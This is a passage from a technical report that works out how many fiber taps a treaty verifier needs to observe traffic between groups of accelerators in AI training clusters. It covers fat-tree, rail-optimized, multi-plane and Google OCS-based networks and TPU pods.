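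Prometheus also shows the limits of this saving, because the networks below the aggregation layer are much larger than a pod of 1,024. There are still many links between regions, since Meta gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair, or 20,000 to 60,000 links at 800 gigabits per second. Meta encrypts those links, so the verifier would later need the operator's keys.

A narrower top tier makes it no safer to leave links untapped, so the verifier still has to cover all 2,048. With 256 uplinks at 400 gigabits per second, a pod can still send 12.8 terabytes per second to the others, nearly a hundred times the 134 gigabytes per second that the 671-billion-parameter model needed for gradient exchange at every step. The operator does lose some speed on jobs that span pods.

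Some networks have more capacity above the leaf switches than below them. AMD recommends about 16% more, to ease congestion. In a cluster of 8,192 accelerators with links of equal speed, that would mean about 9,500 links between leaf and spine, and the smallest cut would be at the links between the servers and the leaf switches.

### Tapping one direction

Optical links in data centers normally use separate fibers for each direction. Cankaya describes a common 400-gigabit type with 16 fibers, eight each way. A passive tap needs a splitter on each fiber it copies and one receiver for each direction. A verifier who copies both directions of the 8,192 spine–core links therefore needs 16,384 receivers, each running at 400 gigabits per second.

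Tapping both directions of every spine–core link copies each packet between pods twice. A packet from pod 1 to pod 2, for example, goes up one link in pod 1 and down another in pod 2. If the verifier taps only the upward direction in every pod, it copies each packet once, as the packet leaves its pod. The taps in pod 2 copy any reply. This halves the number of receivers to 8,192 and also halves the amount of data to record.

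This works whatever paths the switches select, because the only links out of a pod go up. The same holds between leaf and spine, where the upward fibers carry every packet bound for another leaf exactly once, whether that leaf is in the same pod or a different one.

With taps only in the upward direction, it matters more that an inspector checks that each splitter is on the fiber carrying light away from the pod and that the core switches connect only to pods. A splitter copies light traveling one way, so if someone has swapped the two fibers, the tap will record the wrong direction or nothing at all. Upward taps would also miss everything sent by a storage machine attached directly to a core switch, because its data would go down into the pods without ever going up. In the running example, the eight pods use all 8,192 ports on the 128 core switches, so a port that led anywhere else would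 leave a pod one link short.

### Leaving one pod untapped

The verifier can copy all traffic between the eight pods by tapping both directions on the core links of only seven. A packet between two tapped pods crosses taps in both, and a packet to or from the eighth pod crosses a tap in the other pod. This takes 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 taps instead of 8,192.

Leaving one pod untapped reduces the number of links to tap by 12.5% with eight pods, by half with two, and by under 2% in a full fat-tree with 64. This is most useful when one part of a cluster is awkward to reach, perhaps because its cables run through a room the operator doesn't want inspectors to enter. However, it removes redundancy. With eight pods, if a tap on one of the seven tapped pods fails, no other tap records the traffic it would have captured between that pod and the untapped one.

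The two savings do not combine.

| Taps between spine and core | Links with taps | Receivers | Traffic between pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pods, both directions | 8,192 | 16,384 | All copied, twice |
| Eight pods, upward only | 8,192 | 8,192 | All copied, once |
| Seven pods, both directions | 7,168 | 14,336 | All copied, mostly twice |
| Seven pods, upward only | 7,168 | 7,168 | Nothing that the eighth pod sends |

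The arrangement in the last row fails because the eighth pod's packets go up through untapped links and come down in the other pods, where the taps record only the upward direction. To catch them, the verifier would have to add receivers for the downward direction in all seven of those pods, which takes seven pods' worth of receivers to save one. If receivers and recording equipment are the main expense, the best choice is to record the upward direction in every pod. If installing each tap is the main expense, it is better to record both directions in seven pods and leave out the eighth.

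### Separating many groups at once

The max-flow min-cut theorem covers two groups, but the verifier has to separate eight pods, or 256 leaf switches, from one another. Computer scientists call this the multiterminal or multiway cut problem. Each group contains a marked point, called a terminal, and the task is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates all the terminals from one another.

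Going from two terminals to three makes the problem much harder. Ford and Fulkerson had already noticed that their theorem fails when traffic flows between several separate pairs of points, and they give a small network in which the smallest cut has a capacity of 4 but the largest flow is only 3. Dahlhaus, Johnson and colleagues (1994), in *Complexity of multiterminal cuts*, proved that finding the best cut is NP-hard for three or more terminals, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow.

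They also gave a simple method that comes close, with a cost of at most 2 − 2/k times the minimum for k terminals (here k is the number of groups, not ports). Lecture notes from George Mason University set out the steps:

1. For each terminal, find the smallest cut that isolates it from all the others. This is the easy, two-group problem.
2. Throw away the most expensive of these cuts.
3. Put taps on all the links in the cuts that remain.

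For the eight pods, the method finds eight cuts of 1,024 links each, discards one and keeps the other seven, a total of 7,168 links. Leaving one pod untapped is thus an instance of a general technique. For eight groups, the method guarantees only an answer within 1.75 times the minimum, which doesn't rule out a solution with as few as 4,096 taps. Later researchers lowered this factor to 1.5 with a more elaborate method, according to notes from UC Santa Cruz.

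The verifier actually faces an even harder problem, because it isn't told which accelerators belong together. The limit on unobserved groups sets only their maximum size, N, so the verifier can divide the cluster in any way that respects it. This is a form of balanced partitioning, which is also NP-hard in general. For an irregular network, the verifier would have to search an enormous number of groupings, with no simple way to tell whether a better one existed.

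### Research on placing monitors

Network engineers have worked on a related problem since the early 2000s, when internet providers wanted to measure traffic without monitoring every link. Suh, Guo and colleagues (2004), in *Locating network monitors*, start from a list of a network's flows and the links each one uses. They ask which links to monitor to capture the most traffic within a budget, or to capture a given share at the lowest cost. They prove that every version of the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method that keeps adding the link that captures the most new traffic for its price came close to the best answer on real and synthetic networks. A small number of monitors often captured most of the traffic.

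Chaudet, Fleury and colleagues (2005), in *Surveillance passive dans l'Internet*, show that capturing all the traffic amounts to the minimum set cover problem, which means finding the fewest sets that together include every item. Each link is a set, and its items are the paths that use it. They improved on an earlier exact method, cutting the time to solve the problem for 80% of traffic on a network of 29 routers and 11,130 paths from 873 seconds to 34. They also remark that covering the last few percent of traffic is very expensive and brings a network operator little benefit.

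Treaty verification differs from this in two ways. First, the taps must cover the last few percent too, because even a handful of untapped links can carry a large model's gradients. Second, traffic can take many paths, and the verifier does not control which ones it takes. Suh and colleagues assume that each flow follows a single path, and Chaudet and colleagues assume that it has only a few. An internet provider knows its routes because it sets them, but in an AI cluster the operator sets the routes and may change them after the verifier's taps are in place. A fat-tree also has far more paths. With 48-port switches, Al-Fares and colleagues count 576 equally short paths between two machines in different pods. The verifier therefore has to cover every possible path between groups, which turns the set cover problem back into a multiway cut.

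Security researchers Sankaran, Raghothaman and Collins come closer to the verifier's requirement in *Optimal Flow Collector Placement In Experimental Networks*. They treat complete coverage as a hard rule because an intruder's traffic may consist of only a few packets. They put monitors at machines and routers, not on links. To avoid recording the same flow many times, they use maximum flow to assign each path to a particular monitor, which records only its assigned paths. In simulations on ring-shaped networks of 25 to 150 nodes, complete coverage became typical only when about 60% or more of the nodes had monitors. A fat-tree does better because it needs taps on only one tier, which is a third of the compute links, and tapping that tier's upward fibers avoids duplicates without assigning paths.

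### Why a fat-tree makes the problem easy

Harris and Ross simplified their rail network by drawing one point for each operating district instead of one for each junction. A fat-tree allows the same simplification, with one point for each pod, and its pods are identical. Each core switch has eight links to each of the eight pods. It can keep untapped links to at most one pod, so the verifier has to tap at least 56 of its 64 links, and the choice of pod doesn't change that number. For all 128 core switches, the minimum is 128 × 56 = 7,168 links.

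Mixing taps at different tiers, or using groups that cut across pods, would not do better, as a short argument shows. Suppose a non-blocking fat-tree has A accelerators and the verifier wants no unobserved group larger than N.

Each leaf and spine switch has as many upward links as downward links, so we can pair them one-to-one at random. Following the pairs up from an accelerator gives a chain of three links ending at a core switch, and no two accelerators' chains share a link. Each pod has the same number of links to every core switch, so each accelerator's chain is equally likely to end at any of them.

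In any placement of taps that meets the verifier's limit, each core switch is in an unobserved group with at most N accelerators. So on average, at most N of the A chains connect an accelerator to a core switch in its own group, and at least A − N run from one group to another. Each chain between groups must contain a tapped link. Since the chains share no links, the verifier needs at least A − N taps.

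| Largest unobserved group allowed (N) | Fewest taps possible (A − N) | A placement that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,184 | All server–leaf links except one server's |
| 32 | 8,160 | All leaf–spine links except one leaf's |
| 1,024 | 7,168 | All spine–core links except one pod's |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | All spine–core links of four pods |

The table assumes conventional wiring and counts only compute links. Halving the number of taps would let half the cluster work together unobserved. Unless the network is oversubscribed, the verifier needs close to one tap per accelerator for any limit that is small compared with the cluster, whatever the arrangement.

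It also makes sense to move the taps down a tier when the group-size limit falls between two tiers, even if the verifier already has taps between spine and core. With the faster Blackwell chips and high utilization, the group-size formula gave N = 570, so pods of 1,024 are too large. Dividing each pod into two halves of 512, each with 16 leaves and 16 spines, would mean tapping the 512 links between the halves as well as the pod's 1,024 links to the core, for a total of 12,288 across the cluster. Tapping every leaf–spine link instead would take 8,192 taps, leave groups of only 32, and make the taps at the core redundant.

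Real clusters are less regular than the formula assumes. An operator may have left some pods half full, added newer machines with different switches, or kept spare links between a few spines. The verifier can still use the isolating-cut method on the actual graph. Its weak guarantee does little harm, because a cut that is larger than necessary requires some extra taps but still separates the groups.

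## Rail-optimized and multi-plane networks

The tap counts for a fat-tree assumed that all eight of a server's network connections go to the same leaf switch. In the 8,192-accelerator cluster they go to eight different leaf switches, one for each rail. The cluster still has 8,192 links at every tier, so the number of taps doesn't change, but more accelerators can reach each other without their traffic crossing a tap.

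### Two transfers inside a scalable unit

Suppose GPU 1 in server 1 of a scalable unit sends data to GPU 1 in server 20. Both GPUs connect to leaf switch 1, so the data crosses only that switch.

Suppose GPU 4 in server 1 has data for GPU 5 in server 20. These GPUs are on different rails, and in the switched network the only route from leaf 4 to leaf 5 goes through a spine switch. Juniper's *Rail Optimized Fabric* describes a way to avoid the spine. Server 1 first moves the data over its internal NVLink to its own GPU 5, which then sends it through leaf 5 to server 20. Taps on the leaf–spine links therefore copy neither transfer.

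The detour over NVLink is PXN, a feature of NVIDIA's communication library that an operator can turn on or off before each job. With PXN off, the second transfer goes up from leaf 4 to a spine and down to leaf 5, so an uplink tap copies it. A verifier shouldn't rely on this, because the operator loses little by leaving PXN on. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) calculates the slowdown for a very demanding pattern, in which every GPU sends the same amount of data to every other. The detour adds a trip over the internal links, which in an H100 server are about nine times as fast as the network connections, so the whole exchange takes about 11% longer.

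### A larger unobserved group

With taps on every leaf–spine link, the largest group of accelerators that can communicate unobserved is the whole scalable unit of 256 under rail wiring, compared with 32 under conventional wiring. A server is effectively a single point on the verifier's graph, because its eight GPUs can always exchange data internally. Conventional wiring attaches each server to one leaf switch, while rail wiring attaches it to eight and so joins those leaves into one connected piece.

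The size of the group is

servers per leaf × accelerators per server,

or 32 × 8 = 256 here. It grows with the number of ports on the switch. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, a paper from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip makers, describe current switches that carry 51.2 terabits per second. Such a switch can work as 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second or as 512 ports of 100. In the second mode a non-blocking leaf has 256 ports for servers, and with eight accelerators per server the group grows to 2,048.

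The smallest group that could break a compute limit of 10²⁵ operations ranged from 570 to 3,200 accelerators. A group of 256 is smaller than all of these and a group of 2,048 is larger than most, so taps that are adequate in one cluster can be inadequate in another with the same tiers and wiring style.

The number of servers per leaf isn't always the number of downward ports. A Cisco reference design connects up to about 8,000 GPUs with 128 leaf switches and 64 spines, and it puts two rails on each leaf (1 with 5, 2 with 6, and so on). Each leaf has 64 downward ports, but every server uses two of them, so a leaf serves 32 servers and the group is still 256 GPUs. An inspector can get the same answer by multiplying the downward ports on a leaf by the number of different leaves that one server connects to, here 64 × 4. This calculation requires examining only one leaf and one server, although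 the inspector still has to confirm that the rest of the unit follows the same pattern.

The verifier can still leave one scalable unit untapped, which saves slightly more than before. Tapping both directions on the uplinks of the other 31 takes 7,936 taps instead of 8,192.

### Where the rails meet

Tap placement higher in the network depends on where the rails meet, which a count of switches doesn't show. In one arrangement, the eight leaves of a scalable unit connect to the same set of spines, so the rails meet at the spine tier and a pod is a block of 128 servers. The pods of 1,024 use this arrangement. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes larger networks in which each rail has its own spines and the rails meet only at the third tier.

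The running example's inventory fits this second arrangement equally well. Each rail contains 1,024 accelerators, one from every server in the cluster, and needs 32 leaves and 32 spines. The eight rails together need 256 leaves and 256 spines, and 128 core switches join them, which matches NVIDIA's totals. But below the core, there are eight separate networks that each reach all 1,024 servers. An accelerator can pass data over NVLink to the right rail, then reach any server through that rail's leaves and spines without going through the core. If the verifier taps every spine–core link, the unobserved group is the entire cluster.

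| Where the verifier puts taps | Links | Conventional wiring | Rails that meet at the spine | Rails that meet at the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server–leaf | 8,192 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leaf–spine | 8,192 | 32 | 256 | 256 |
| Spine–core | 8,192 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 8,192 |

The last three columns give the largest unobserved group. An inspector can tell the two rail arrangements apart by tracing the uplinks of the eight leaves that serve one server. If those leaves share spines, the rails connect at the spines. If they have no spine in common, taps at the core do not separate any groups.

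### Rail-only networks

Some designers go further and never connect the rails. Wang and colleagues argued for this after calculating the traffic of four language models, with 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on up to 3,072 GPUs. They based the calculation on the models' dimensions and how the operator would divide the work, not on measurements from a running cluster. More than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged nothing. Over three-quarters of the data came from splitting individual layers among GPUs and stayed inside single servers. For the largest model, a pair of GPUs exchanged around 300 gigabytes within a server and 6 gigabytes across the network, and all network traffic stayed within a rail.

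A training run that spans several scalable units sends gradients over leaf–spine links, where taps can copy them, while a job inside one unit does not. In the running example, each rail has 32 leaf switches, one in each unit, so data going from GPU 1 in one unit to GPU 1 in another has to cross a spine even though it stays on the same rail.

In a rail-only network, the operator removes the switches that join the rails and uses the freed leaf ports for more servers. Wang and colleagues compare the cost of the two designs for 32,768 GPUs, assuming 128-port switches and scale-up domains of 256 GPUs. A conventional rail-optimized network needs 1,280 switches, while a rail-only network needs 256, each connecting all 128 GPUs of one rail. No switch in the rail-only cluster connects to another switch, so the 32,768 links between GPUs and leaves are the only place to put taps on the compute network.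 Even with taps on all of them, the verifier couldn't observe traffic within a scale-up domain. If the verifier skipped one rail, that rail would join all the domains into one unobserved group.

A single-tier network with 64-port leaves and eight-accelerator servers can connect 64 × 8 = 512 accelerators. With 512-port leaves, it can connect 4,096, which is more than the 3,200 H200-class chips that could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. A cluster of that size may therefore have no upper tier for a verifier to tap.

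A "rail-only" network can still have spines, because a rail that outgrows a single switch gets its own small fat-tree. The AMD cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* has a "rails-only" network with two levels, including four spine switches for each of its four leaves. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a similar network, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) calls "multi-plane". Each of the eight GPUs in a server connects to a separate two-tier fat-tree, which this report would call a rail, and data moves between these networks only inside a server.

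DeepSeek's design could connect 16,384 GPUs with 64-port switches, though the company deployed just over 2,000. At full size, each of the eight fat-trees would have 2,048 leaf–spine links. Tapping all 16,384 links would separate the GPUs into groups of 256, while tapping only seven of the eight fat-trees would leave all the GPUs connected through the eighth. Operators have no performance reason to avoid such a design. DeepSeek rewired its cluster to compare separate and joined rails, and trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs at 272.8 billion tokens per day with separate rails and 272.5 billion with joined ones, a difference within measurement error.

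Other operators have kept their spine switches. The Japanese cluster in *SAKURAONE* (2025) has 16 leaf switches in two pods, all connected to the same eight spines. Its designers considered a rail-only network but chose the rail-optimized version because it was easier to expand and more resilient. A verifier who only wants to separate the two pods can tap just the uplinks of one pod.

### The objection that rails are only workload placement

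Some network engineers think rails have little to do with network design. *Rail-Optimized Networking for AI Workloads*, a post on the ipSpace blog, describes a rail-optimized cluster as an ordinary leaf-and-spine network whose operator places jobs so that most traffic stays within leaf switches. The idea was already old when the blogger presented it in 2014. Vendors sometimes describe rails similarly. IP Infusion's *AI Fabric Reference Design* calls them a "wiring and locality discipline" and uses 32 leaves and 16 spines for 1,024 GPUs, as many as a conventional non-blocking network needs.

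This objection is correct that the number of taps is the same with and without rails, but the size of the unobserved group depends on the cables. An operator can move a job between machines without changing the verifier's graph, but connecting a server to eight leaves instead of one joins those leaves in the graph, even if no job ever uses the path between them.

Job placement affects what the taps record. A well-placed job can keep 256 accelerators busy for weeks while the unit's uplinks carry almost no traffic, so an inspector can't treat low uplink traffic as evidence that the chips are idle.

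The blogger compares rail-only networks to the storage networks of the 1990s, when companies connected each server to two separate networks, A and B, so that one could fail safely. Monitoring equipment on network A recorded no traffic from network B. Similarly, monitoring equipment on one plane, or on one rail in a network where the rails never meet, records no traffic from the others.

### One cut for each plane

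In a multi-plane network, each accelerator's network card can send any packet into any plane, so data doesn't need to detour over NVLink to change planes. In the Spectrum-X design that Khashab and colleagues describe, the card picks one of four planes for each packet, based on congestion. Taps on one plane would copy roughly a quarter of every large transfer, so each plane needs its own complete cut of tapped links.

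If only seven of a network's eight planes have taps, the whole cluster can still communicate unobserved through the eighth. With a 100-gigabit-per-second link from each accelerator to each plane, 256 accelerators can send 3.2 terabytes per second through a single plane. That is about 24 times the 134 gigabytes per second that the 671-billion-parameter model needed to exchange gradients at every step.

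Operators like planes because slower ports give each switch many more connections, so a two-tier network can hold more accelerators. Arista (2026), a switch manufacturer, gives the limits for one, two and four planes, and Araujo and colleagues give the limit for eight. All four designs provide 800 gigabits per second per accelerator using 51.2-terabit switches. The last column assumes eight-accelerator servers with one rail per accelerator.

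| Planes | Ports per switch | Largest two-tier cluster | Leaf–spine links in all planes | Unobserved group with taps on those links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 800 Gb/s | 64 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 256 |
| 2 × 400 Gb/s | 128 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 512 |
| 4 × 200 Gb/s | 256 | 32,768 | 131,072 | 1,024 |
| 8 × 100 Gb/s | 512 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 |

The number of links per accelerator rises with the number of planes, but each link is slower, so the amount of data to copy per accelerator stays the same. However, the verifier has fewer group sizes to choose from. In the running example, with rails that meet at the spine, taps at successive tiers leave groups of 8, 256 or 1,024 accelerators. In the eight-plane network, the only options are 8 and 2,048. If the limit is 570, the verifier has to tap all 1,048,576 connections to the servers. Splitting the groups of 2,048 some other way would take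 more taps, because the verifier would need to tap server connections as well as leaf uplinks.

A multi-plane cluster needs a third tier only above about 131,000 accelerators. Khashab and colleagues put the limit for three tiers at about 16 million accelerators, so a fourth is unlikely to be needed for some time. The design is also spreading quickly. Spectrum-X networks connect more than a million GPUs at tens of NVIDIA's customers, though some of these networks have only a single plane.

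A verifier can compare traffic across planes as a consistency check. Araujo and colleagues report that their protocol spreads traffic equally over the planes, so a plane that looks worse than the others usually has a fault. If one plane carries noticeably more or less traffic than the rest, the operator should be able to explain why. But an even spread does not guarantee coverage, because in this protocol the sending network card picks each packet's exact path, and the operator configures the card.

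Shuffle boxes and parallel links make the links harder to count. Spectrum-X clusters use shuffle boxes, passive optical boxes that rearrange the fibers between network cards and leaves, so the path of a fiber isn't obvious from its two visible cables. In clusters below the maximum size, pairs of switches often have several parallel links. Khashab and colleagues give the example of replacing 100 spines that use a tenth of their ports with ten fully used ones, each with ten links to every leaf. A declaration that listed each pair of connected switches once would undercount those links tenfold.

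Planes don't have to be fat-trees either. Wang (2026), in *Multi-Plane HyperX*, proposes planes whose switches connect directly to one another, with no spine tier. The tier formulas don't apply to such a network, so the verifier would have to calculate cuts on each plane's actual graph.

### Clusters of 100,000 accelerators

OpenAI and Microsoft use the multi-plane design for their largest training clusters. Araujo and colleagues write that a conventional three-tier network of 800-gigabit ports can connect at most 65,536 accelerators, so connecting 100,000 would require a fourth tier, an oversubscribed network or several independent rails. An eight-plane network can connect 131,072 in two tiers, with two-thirds as many optical modules and three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier network. They have built clusters with four planes and with eight, and describe training jobs on 50,000 and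 75,000 GPUs.

According to the published details, each server has four network cards and connects to 16 leaf switches in the four-plane clusters and 32 in the eight-plane ones, so its four cards use four different leaves in every plane. Each leaf has 256 downward ports, so tapping every leaf–spine link in an eight-plane cluster would still leave unobserved groups of at least 256 × 4 = 1,024 network cards.

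Alibaba's HPN 7.0 network has fewer planes. According to the SONiC Foundation's *SONiC Alibaba Data Center Network Use Case* (2024), 16 leaf switches form a segment of up to about 1,000 GPUs, and each segment connects to two independent planes of up to 64 spine switches each. Tapping a segment's uplinks into both planes would leave the segment as the unobserved group, which is about the size of a pod in the running example but one tier lower.

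Alibaba has since connected these clusters to one another. Alibaba Cloud (2026) reported in March that larger models and the separation of prefill from decode were shifting AI traffic from within clusters to between them, and gave an example with ten linked clusters. Taps on leaf uplinks still capture traffic between clusters, because it has to leave its segment through those uplinks. Taps at the top of a single cluster may miss it if the operator attaches the new links to switches below them.

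Meta's largest clusters have more tiers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes rack switches, which connect the GPUs in a rack, cluster switches, which connect the racks of an "AI zone", and aggregation switches, which connect the zones of a building and extend the network to other buildings. Meta reduced oversubscription between zones to 2.8:1, from 7:1 in the network that trained Llama 3. Assuming links of equal speed, this raises the number of links above the zones from about 1,200 to about 2,900 for every 8,192 accelerators, which gives a verifier two and a half times as many links to tap.

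Meta places jobs along this network's natural boundaries. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes keeping each copy of a model within a single zone or building and putting other copies in other buildings, because latency between buildings is about 30 times latency within a rack. The links between buildings then carry mostly gradient exchange, which is the traffic a verifier most wants to observe when enforcing a compute limit. But taps on those links miss all traffic within a building, so they can't enforce a limit of a few thousand accelerators.

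### Larger scale-up domains

Even taps on every server–leaf link miss the traffic inside each scale-up domain, and these domains are getting more powerful. At 40% utilization, a server with eight H200s would need about 99 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, while a Blackwell NVL72 rack would need about 4.4 years.

NVIDIA has announced much larger racks, and Wang and colleagues' model of training speed suggests why operators might want them. Expanding the domain from 8 GPUs to 256 cut the time per training step by about 31% for a model with 146 billion parameters. But the gains flatten as domains grow. With 256 GPUs per domain, the 146-billion-parameter model trained only 4.1% slower than it would if every GPU in the cluster shared one domain, and a trillion-parameter model's training speed improved little beyond 32 GPUs. These results suggest that training alone gives operators little reason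 to go past a few hundred GPUs per domain, although inference may give them other reasons.

A larger NVLink domain also changes what one tap per server achieves. Baker and colleagues list this as a possible placement, and in the H200 design it isolates eight GPUs. In an NVL72 rack, NVLink joins all 18 four-GPU servers, so they could work together unobserved even if every server's network connections had taps.

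Taps higher in the network also lose resolution as scale-up domains grow, because a larger domain can connect to more leaf switches. Wang and colleagues define a rail by an accelerator's position in its scale-up domain, so a rack of 72 would have 72 rails. With 256 downward ports per leaf, one leaf would serve 256 racks, and the unobserved group would be 256 × 72 = 18,432 accelerators. An operator might prefer simpler cabling with only four rails, one for each GPU position in a server. Each rack would then take 18 ports on each of its four leaves, a leaf would serve 14 racks, and the group would be 14 × 72 = 1,008. Both layouts have the same switches and the same number of leaf–spine links to tap. With Blackwell chips at 40% utilization, 1,300 accelerators could reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so the smaller group is below that threshold and the larger one is about 14 times above it.

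Even the four-rail layout can fail if a rack is split between two groups of leaves. Fourteen racks use 252 of a leaf's 256 ports, and an operator might fill the remaining four with part of a fifteenth rack and connect the rest of it to the next group of leaves. NVLink inside that rack would then join the two groups. If the operator kept filling every port this way, each leaf group would share a rack with the next until racks and leaf groups lined up again after 128 racks, and the unobserved group would contain 9,216 accelerators. An inspector should therefore check that all 18 servers of each rack connect to the same set of leaves, and treat any rack that straddles two sets as a link between them.

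## Google's networks with optical circuit switches

The cuts counted so far depend on cables staying where technicians put them. In Google's data center networks and TPU pods, optical circuit switches (OCSes) can change where a fiber leads. Taps that cover every path between two groups of accelerators under one switch setting may miss a path under another, so the verifier needs a cut that covers every path under all settings.

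### How an OCS joins two fibers

Google makes its own OCS, called Palomar, and uses the name Apollo for the layer of these switches in its data centers. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the switch works. Each fiber ends at a small lens that turns its light into a narrow beam. The beam strikes one tilting mirror, then a second, and enters a fiber on the other side of the switch. By tilting the two mirrors, the switch can join any of 136 fibers on one side to any of 136 on the other. Cameras and a separate infrared beam help the control software keep the mirrors aligned.

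A packet switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads each packet's header to pick a port, and sends the packet out on a new beam. An OCS passes the original light through to another fiber, so it works with any protocol and data rate and draws at most 108 watts. A verifier therefore can't get byte counts or addresses from an OCS, and the OCS can't copy traffic to a monitoring port, as many packet switches can. Its control software records only which fiber connects to which. That list is useful when the operator has to declare its OCS settings, but evidence of the traffic has to come from the fibers.

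The rest of the network doesn't reveal an OCS either. *Jupiter Evolving* (Poutievski, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2022) explains that most of Google's control software works with a logical map, in which two blocks of machines have a direct link. An inspector who relied on that map would find the links but not the mirrors that can redirect them.

### Tap the fiber, not the circuit

A link between two blocks consists of a fiber from the first block to the front panel of an OCS, a path across the mirrors, and a fiber from the OCS to the second block. When Google rearranges the links in Jupiter, its main data center network, it usually reprograms only the mirrors and leaves the fibers at the front panel in place.

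The verifier should therefore tap the fixed fibers between blocks and OCSes, choosing them on the assumption that each OCS can make every connection its hardware allows. If the verifier's graph represents each OCS as a node, like any other switch, the minimum cut between two groups covers every setting. A verifier who tapped only the circuits currently connecting two groups would have a complete cut only until the circuits next changed.

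Poutievski and colleagues report that one such reconfiguration can affect from a few hundred links to tens of thousands. Google can convert a network with spine switches into one without them by reprogramming mirrors. Taps planned around the spines would then have little or nothing to copy, while taps on the blocks' fibers would keep working. Simulations suggested that changing the links between blocks more often than every few weeks brought little benefit, but the researchers expected large machine learning jobs to alter that.

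The construction of the switch also lets the verifier use fewer taps. Google calls the two sides of an OCS north and south (the names are unrelated to north-south traffic), and a circuit can only join a north fiber to a south one. If the verifier taps every north fiber, each circuit has exactly one tapped end, however the mirrors are set.

Suppose the operator of the 8,192-accelerator cluster replaced its 128 core switches with OCSes. If each uplink used a single fiber, 32 switches of Palomar's size would have enough ports. If an OCS could join any two of its fibers, the verifier could leave only one pod's fibers untapped at each switch and would need 7,168 taps, as with the core switches. Because a circuit always connects the north side to the south side, tapping one side is enough, which takes 4,096 taps. This requires fewer splitters but no fewer receivers, because each tap has to copy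 both directions. The taps need 8,192 receivers, the same number as recording only the outgoing light from all eight pods.

An inspector has to confirm which side of the switch each fiber plugs into, because the saving disappears if any fiber on the north side lacks a tap.

### Jupiter: blocks with no spine between them

Google's Jupiter network once had the usual tiers, with spine switches joining blocks of racks. Google replaced the spine with direct connections between blocks through optical circuit switches (OCSes), which reduced the network's cost by 30% and its power use by 41%. In an example from Poutievski and colleagues, each block has 512 uplinks. These uplinks form the cut around the block, so a verifier who taps all of them copies everything the block exchanges with the others. Tapping only the north fibers is enough to separate every block from every other. This takes 256 taps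 per block if each block's uplinks are split evenly between the north and south sides.

A block's number of working uplinks can grow, because Google installs most blocks with only half their optical modules and adds the rest later, while the network is running. It can also lay fiber to the OCSes for blocks that haven't arrived yet. A verifier who taps only the fibers in use when installing taps might therefore cover 256 uplinks on a block that later has 512. Tapping or sealing the unused fibers at the same time is safer.

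Poutievski and colleagues list new blocks, additional OCSes and repairs as events that move the fixed fibers. Adding OCSes requires staff to redistribute existing fibers by hand, although Google's layout keeps each move within one rack. After any such work, an inspector should check that every tap is still on its intended fiber.

In Jupiter, about 60% of the traffic between blocks takes the direct link, and the rest passes through one other block on the way. In one example with three blocks, A has 30 terabits per second to send to C, and it sends 25 directly and 5 through B. Taps on the fibers that currently carry the A–C circuits would copy only five-sixths of this traffic, while taps on all of A's uplinks would copy all of it.

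The detours also produce duplicates. If the taps record the light leaving every block, they make one copy of a direct packet and two copies of a packet that passes through another block, for an average of 1.4 copies per packet. Recording both directions at every block doubles the average to 2.8.

The amount of duplication depends on the operator's routing. In one network, matching the links to the traffic lowered the average number of block-to-block hops from 1.64 to 1.04. In another, Google switched off traffic-aware routing for a day, and the average rose from 1.41 to 1.96. Since Jupiter allows at most one intermediate block, a verifier who records only outgoing light can plan for at most two copies of each packet. The second copy is somewhat useful as a check, because a packet that passes through a block unchanged should have the same payload fingerprint each time it leaves a block.

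Reconfiguration can also change the speed of a tapped fiber. About two-thirds of Google's networks mix blocks of different generations, and a link runs at the speed of its slower end. If a fiber from a 200-gigabit block connects to another 200-gigabit block one month and a 100-gigabit block the next, the tap's receiver has to handle both speeds.

Taps on the uplinks don't capture traffic that stays within a block, so each block is an unobserved group. Google built Jupiter for mixed work such as search, advertising and video, so the number of uplinks doesn't reveal how many accelerators a block contains. An inspector has to count the accelerators.

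### Separating two halves of a TPU pod

Each chip in a TPU pod connects directly to six neighbors in a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join up. The chips forward packets for one another instead of sending them through packet switches. A pod is a scale-up domain, like a server whose GPUs are joined by NVLink, but part of its traffic travels over optical fiber that a verifier can tap.

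Google's TPU v4, in use since 2020, has pods of 4,096 chips. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian et al., 2023) describes a pod as 64 racks, each holding a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips with electrical wiring inside. Sixteen optical cables leave each of a cube's six faces, so each cube has 96 and the pod has 6,144, all of which lead to 48 OCSes. Cables from matching positions on opposite faces go to the same OCS, so every OCS receives one cable from a "+" face and one from a "−" face of each cube. The OCS builds the torus by joining the "+" cable of one cube to the "−" cable of the next.

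Suppose the cubes form a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, and the verifier wants to separate it into two halves of 2,048. The boundary through the middle crosses 16 × 16 = 256 links. Because the torus wraps around, another 256 links connect the halves at the outer edges. If the circuits never changed, 512 taps would be enough.

Google changes the arrangement of the circuits to suit the job. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compares arrangements of a full pod for three language models and finds a different best shape for each.

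| Arrangement of 4,096 chips | Links between two halves | Model that trained fastest on it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 256 | 32 | 70 billion parameters |
| 8 × 16 × 32 | 256 | 35 billion parameters |
| 16 × 16 × 16 | 512 | 150 billion parameters |
| Any that the OCSes allow | Up to 3,072 | – |

The link counts apply if the verifier divides the longest side in two. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the long, thin shape was 3.3 times as fast as the 16 × 16 × 16 one, so an operator has a strong reason to change the arrangement between jobs.

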